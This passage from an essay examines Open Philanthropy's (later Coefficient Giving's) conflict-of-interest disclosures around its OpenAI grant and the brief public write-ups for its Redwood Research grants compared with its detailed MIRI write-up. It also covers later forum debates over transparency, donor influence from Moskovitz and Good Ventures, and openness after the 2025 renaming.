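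Open Philanthropy left a few old disclosures in place, either because people had already discussed them publicly elsewhere or because they were important to the basic case for a grant. It also kept the option to publish new ones when this would help others learn from its work and give more effectively. That test does not include the usual purpose of disclosing a conflict, which is to help readers judge whether a grantmaker was biased.

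The OpenAI disclosure remained public. In a later Effective Altruism Forum discussion of conflicts of interest, one commenter argued that Open Philanthropy might not mention such ties publicly if a similar situation arose again. The commenter suspected that the disclosure might have remained only because people had discussed it before the policy changed, but did not know whether they had. Hoffman's essay shows that people had discussed it by then, so the first exception could apply. The second could too, since Open Philanthropy had listed its informal relationships with OpenAI staff among the things that would help the partnership.

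The same exchange partly supports the concern for privacy. The person who started it had repeated a rumour about a staff member's personal life, and another participant asked for the reference to be deleted because the people involved had not consented. Publishing ties can expose private relationships, but readers who suspect favouritism may rely on gossip if a funder publishes none.

Some other funders disclose relationships publicly. GiveWell (2013) kept a public page of ties between its people and the organizations it works with, and was still updating it in February 2024. One entry records a professor's friendship with an employee who had once been his student. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Disclosure of Affiliations* describes a rule that staff and directors must generally stay out of discussions about grantees with whom they or their families have a relationship, and that the foundation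 must disclose the relationship publicly. The Moore Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* requires people to disclose conflicts to the relevant decision-maker inside the foundation. Open Philanthropy was therefore not the only funder to use internal disclosure, though GiveWell and Atlantic show that a funder can publish its ties and keep operating.

### How the organization handles conflicts now

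Under the 2017 policy, Open Philanthropy still required investigators to disclose potentially relevant relationships to the people who approved grants, and the approvers considered those relationships before deciding.

In August 2025, Open Philanthropy's website had a fuller summary that described a more formal process. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, as posted online in June 2026, kept most of that process. Each investigator keeps a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others who might create a conflict in their area, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list, consults the organization's leaders, and may then recommend telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator from the case. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, whether someone else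 can review the grant, and how great the risk of bias appears.

These safeguards are more substantial than anything described on the OpenAI page, but outsiders have to trust that staff apply them. The summary does not report how often the legal team has required an independent reviewer or removed an investigator.

Coefficient Giving now also generally discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, particularly those of grantees and potential grantees. It says directors' duties of loyalty and confidentiality may conflict with their work as grantmakers, and suggests that staff consider attending as observers or giving feedback instead. The August 2025 summary had no section on board service. The current rule allows exceptions, but an arrangement like Karnofsky's would go against its general advice.

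It is less clear whether the 2017 rule on publication is still in force. Open Philanthropy's site still carried it in April 2024. Coefficient Giving's policy covers disclosure inside the organization but does not mention publishing ties on grant pages. The organization also does not appear to have carried the old disclosure policy over to its new site. These omissions are consistent with Coefficient Giving still keeping relationships internal, but do not confirm that it does.

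### Later judgments of the grant

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. He left citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found the rival AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed his relationship with Amodei in 2017, and its grant had paid for the board seat he gave up.

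In a January 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant. Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He treated the value of the grant, which had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions, as a separate question.

Dustin Moskovitz later defended the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may have slowed AI development slightly. Other participants doubted this. One argued that research breakthroughs depend partly on luck, so extra money buys more attempts and might have helped OpenAI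 reach the results that later attracted large investors.

Criticism grew after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. In 2024 a LessWrong user argued that everyone involved in recommending the grant should lose any role in decisions about AI safety. The user thought that OpenAI had predictably put progress ahead of safety, and that the board's failure to remove Altman showed how little influence the grant had bought. The user also thought the association had given OpenAI credibility and encouraged people to work there. A defender replied that the grant was meant to influence OpenAI, not to speed it up, and that for a time Altman's removal had looked like it might last. Another commenter thought the real mistake was losing the board seat rather than buying it.

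Open Philanthropy could have explained the OpenAI grant well in 2017 even if the grant was a mistake, or poorly even if it was a good decision. The grant page gave the reasons for the partnership openly enough that people could argue about them seven years later. Less is public about the results. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, but board discussions are confidential. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but he was not sure how much more anyone could legally share.

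## Criticism of how little was published about AI-safety grants, 2018 to 2026

Open Philanthropy published enough about the OpenAI grant for people to argue over it for years, but hardly anything about its grants to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. The Redwood grants came to over $25 million. In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totaling $9.42 million. In 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, and in 2023 it added $5.3 million.

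Open Philanthropy's page on its 2022 grant to Redwood is about 50 words long. It gives the amount, the period, the purpose (general support), and a one-line description of Redwood, and it mentions the 2021 grants and the field. The 2021 page has just as little detail, but it also names the investigator, Nick Beckstead, and notes that Redwood's staff reviewed the text. Readers can't tell from the 2023 page whether the amount halved because Open Philanthropy thought less of Redwood's work, because the grant covered a shorter period, or because Redwood had found other funders.

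### What a long page lets a reader check

Beckstead had also led the investigation of a much smaller grant in 2016, $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote about that grant at length because many people had struggled to judge MIRI's work and donors were likely to want a candid opinion.

MIRI picked five recent results for review. Technical advisors and outside academics read most of them, and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours studying the wider research. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed and thought the results together were roughly what one bright graduate student might produce alone in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year but still made a smaller grant, partly because it thought its own assessment could be wrong and partly to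 recognize MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals.

| What a reader can check | MIRI, 2016 | Redwood, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the judgment | Three named staff members | One named investigator in 2021, nobody in 2022 |
| Evidence | The research itself, with anonymous reviews of three papers | None |
| Doubts | Weak results, little contact with academia, undiplomatic communication | None |
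| Why this amount | The range considered and the reason for choosing within it | None |
| What would justify renewal | A stronger case for the research, or good results elsewhere | None |

Even the MIRI account had a large gap, because Open Philanthropy left out its detailed evaluation of the research agenda and promised to add it later. But readers could hold it to what it had published. In October 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier yearly rate, and gave its reasons in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Open Philanthropy had also funded more groups in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.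 It admitted that its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. A critic could fairly object that the decision relied heavily on one unnamed reviewer. The Redwood pages don't include reasoning that a critic could examine in this way.

Short grant pages aren't always a problem. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* has only a few sentences on a $2.65 million grant, but it refers readers to the earlier accounts for the pros and cons and explains that a committee's combined judgments set the amount. By contrast, Redwood's 2022 page gives no reasons for the grant, and neither does the earlier page it refers to.

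How much Open Philanthropy wrote about a grant depended little on the grant's size. In *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, it gave its rationale for a $100,000 grant and its reservations. In its grant listings, it wrote one sentence about $23.2 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and several about a $2.5 million gift to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. It wrote that staff were impressed by the past work of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and explained what he planned to do with the money and who recommended the gift. An entry of that length for Redwood would have answered some of the obvious questions.

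### What critics asked for

Vasco Grilo, an Effective Altruism Forum user, quoted the 2021 and 2022 Redwood pages as evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantmaking was "very opaque". He wanted to know more about how it made grants, at least the big ones, and how much influence Moskovitz and Tuna had. In another discussion, he asked for more than a paragraph on grants of at least $1 million. He cited neither the 2016 policy nor Karnofsky's 2017 essay.

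Forum users also questioned a grant to the organization Helena. A defender suggested that it was a bet with a small chance of a large success, perhaps in attracting new money for reducing existential risk, but admitted having no inside knowledge of whether that was the goal. Without a published rationale, even supporters had to guess at the grant's purpose. One questioner accepted risky bets and asked only that Open Philanthropy describe what success would look like and why the grantee was well placed to achieve it.

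The same questioner proposed that Open Philanthropy keep its short pages but reply in some detail when a grant drew scrutiny, which by their count had happened only twice recently. Another participant suggested that, in rare cases, a few independent people could see the reasons for a grant under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the grant looked reasonable and the secrecy justified. They were discussing how much openness people expected from Open Philanthropy compared with other foundations, not the essay or AI grants in particular.

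The essay does come up elsewhere. In the comments on "A Personal Statement on FTX", a forum post about the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, someone quoted Karnofsky's passage about how rarely strangers' comments had changed his staff's views. That passage is about the value of feedback and does not mention the length of grant pages. After the 2025 renaming, a forum user who regretted the loss of "radical transparency" quoted the September 2016 policy instead of the essay, and supposed that the change had been coming for a long time.

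The policy is a better document to cite than the essay, because it came first and dealt directly with grant write-ups. Open Philanthropy published its long OpenAI page and its explanation of the larger MIRI grant after the essay, so the essay did not end detailed AI write-ups. Growth may explain much of what followed. BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it* reports that the organization's annual giving has passed $1 billion, about ten times what it recommended in 2016. But growth does not explain why the largest grants often got no more explanation than small ones.

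### The case for short pages

The most straightforward defence of publishing little is that write-ups take staff time. When Grilo compared several funders, an employee of EA Funds objected that its Long-Term Future Fund made about 200 grants a year, while a charity incubator he had praised for its thorough reports produced perhaps four to eight. The fund had written fairly detailed reasons for each grant when it made only 27 in a round.

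The argument that fuller pages take too much staff time works well for small grants. If a fuller page took 20 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $3,000, which is 3 percent of a $100,000 grant but less than 0.03 percent of Redwood's $10.7 million. A defender could reply that good grantmakers are scarce and that their hours are worth far more than their wages. But most of the effort on MIRI went into evaluating the research, which a careful funder might have to do whether or not it published anything.

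One forum user who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses thought they were "pretty good" and wished all of them were public. But the user expected readers to seize on the errors, demand responses, and take up staff time better spent elsewhere, and proposed that readers criticize freely but judge less harshly. Others answered that GiveWell publishes detailed spreadsheets, has dropped whole programmes after outsiders found problems, and still has a good reputation. GiveWell's record is a counterexample to Karnofsky's experience with outside feedback, though its estimates are easier to check than a judgment about an AI research group.

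Critics also pointed out that saying little had not prevented controversy. People argued fiercely about the funding of Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that became a conference venue, before Open Philanthropy had published even a paragraph on the grant. Few critics asked for the full internal documents. One noted that an error in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than an average error in a 30-page report, because the summary should contain the most important reasons. Another suggested publishing parts of the grantee's application, which would take almost no work. That would show what the applicant planned to do, but not why Open Philanthropy believed it would succeed.

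Confidentiality matters more in policy work. Luke Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Karnofsky about transparency in 2013 and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes. His point supports keeping some plans private, though he wasn't defending short grant pages. It applies less to a technical group like Redwood. Grantee privacy is also a fair reason to leave out staffing problems or unflattering comparisons, but a weak one for leaving out the basic case for a grant. A small organization might suffer more than MIRI did from a funder's published doubts.

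Open Philanthropy's defenders were right that few foundations disclose more. Even a critic in the Helena discussion could name only GiveWell as a funder that gives substantial reasons for every grant. Open Philanthropy also continued to explain its work through annual reviews, blog posts and requests for proposals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a 2024 post in which Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, celebrated its AI grantees' influence on policy after the release of ChatGPT. Accounts like this explain the overall strategy but don't show which grants disappointed the staff.

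### The donors' influence

Another defence is that Open Philanthropy owes explanations mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna, who can ask for any detail they want. Grilo, by contrast, argued that Open Philanthropy could safely publish its mistakes because it relied on a billionaire funder who largely agreed with its strategy, whereas charities that depend on public donations have reason to fear criticism.

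Events in 2024 suggest that Grilo underestimated the burden on the donors. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new ones. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees and gave one example of a field Good Ventures would not fund, the possible moral status of digital minds. Forum users asked for a full list and began assembling one.

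Moskovitz wouldn't discuss specific decisions because he thought effective altruists treated additional information as more to attack. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. Readers quoted him in the LessWrong comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode about the dispute. His reason resembles Karnofsky's concern about hostile readers, but Moskovitz was speaking for himself as a donor and describing criticism he had already received. His statement is the clearest evidence that someone deliberately withheld information because of how critics behaved, though it concerns which fields to fund and came years after the short Redwood pages.

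The guest on that episode was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. His main claim, according to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, 2025), was that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his view, a project had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Van Nostrand warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

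Habryka had a stake in the matter, since Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for most of Lightcone's programs. Moskovitz also rejected the word "reputation" as too narrow. He wrote that he could not separate himself from responsibility for what grantees did, and that defending grants used up energy, attention and political influence, all of which he had less of than money. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, admitted knowing little of the background but thought Moskovitz's objections were mainly moral. Habryka replied to a similar point on LessWrong that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline. The two sides agree that the donors' concerns narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund, but disagree about what those concerns were.

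An exchange in late 2024 shows why this matters to applicants. Muehlhauser posted a clarification on the forum to correct what he saw as misconceptions about his team's work. He wrote that the team regularly recommended AI policy projects aimed at conservatives to "several funders". A reader asked whether it was significant that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the limits were fuzzy, that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, and that the real shortage was of promising projects.

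His first post was accurate, but Habryka thought most readers would have taken it to mean that Good Ventures had no such reluctance. The person who had asked the question did not blame the donors for their preferences, but argued that when one funder is so important, people need to know what it won't support, so that other donors can step in and workers can plan their careers. Longer grant pages wouldn't supply this information, because they cover only the grants that went ahead. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, which it would consider case by case.

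### Openness since the renaming

Open Philanthropy did not announce a new policy on grant write-ups when it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its post about the new name, Coefficient Giving described openness as one of several values and no longer central to its identity. The new website changed how readers find grants. Open Philanthropy had kept all its grants in one database. Each field now has its own fund, with a page that lists featured grants and any contributing donors who agree to be named.

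That database had been useful even when its entries were brief. One LessWrong commenter read through about four years of grants and concluded that almost all of those likely to help with superintelligent AI dated from before Karnofsky left. Anyone who disagreed could check the same list. Anyone who repeats the exercise using only featured grants will see only those that Coefficient Giving chose to feature.

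Habryka thinks the organization has also become less open about its ideas. He told Austin Chen, in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), that it had largely given up GiveWell's original approach, very rarely published write-ups that outsiders could check, and no longer had anyone writing the kind of blog Karnofsky used to write. Habryka was then planning a rival system for distributing money. He does not blame the 2017 essay for the change, and had written on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. Coefficient Giving still maintains a blog about its general philosophy, progress and plans, so Habryka's criticism applies more to personal, exploratory writing than to official accounts.

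Ozzie Gooen, another forum user, learned that the team that compared priorities among global catastrophic risks no longer existed. He had heard that a restructuring in mid-2025 moved most of its members elsewhere in the organization. He could find no public announcement, but said he might have missed one. He mentioned neither the essay nor the 2016 policy. An internal reorganization does not usually concern the public, but many people in effective altruism prepare for jobs that depend on this one funder. Gooen had warned earlier that the funder's leadership or direction could change with very little notice to them.

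Coefficient Giving's importance in AI safety also affects who is willing to criticize it. Gooen pointed out that a grantmaker could privately resent a critic and later turn down their application without the critic ever finding out why. Muehlhauser had written that his team was happy to work with its critics. Habryka thought this was true of the staff, but much less so of Good Ventures. Outsiders can't tell from a list of successful grants whether criticism affects funding decisions.

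Some applicants want to know the standards in advance. In 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that the major AI-safety funders had no written criteria for most governance grants. The group had never learned how many meetings with congressional officials or edits to legislation its donors expected for $2 million. Its head had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored every application against published criteria, and partly conceded that it is easier to assign points for housing people than for reducing AI risk. But a funder can explain what it is looking for without assigning points. Muehlhauser's request for proposals did some of this, and Tuna has been clear about the broad direction. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, she accepted that problems such as bias and job disruption deserve attention, but thought that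 Coefficient Giving could contribute more by helping to make increasingly capable AI systems safe and beneficial.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. He does not appear to have publicly revisited the essay since.
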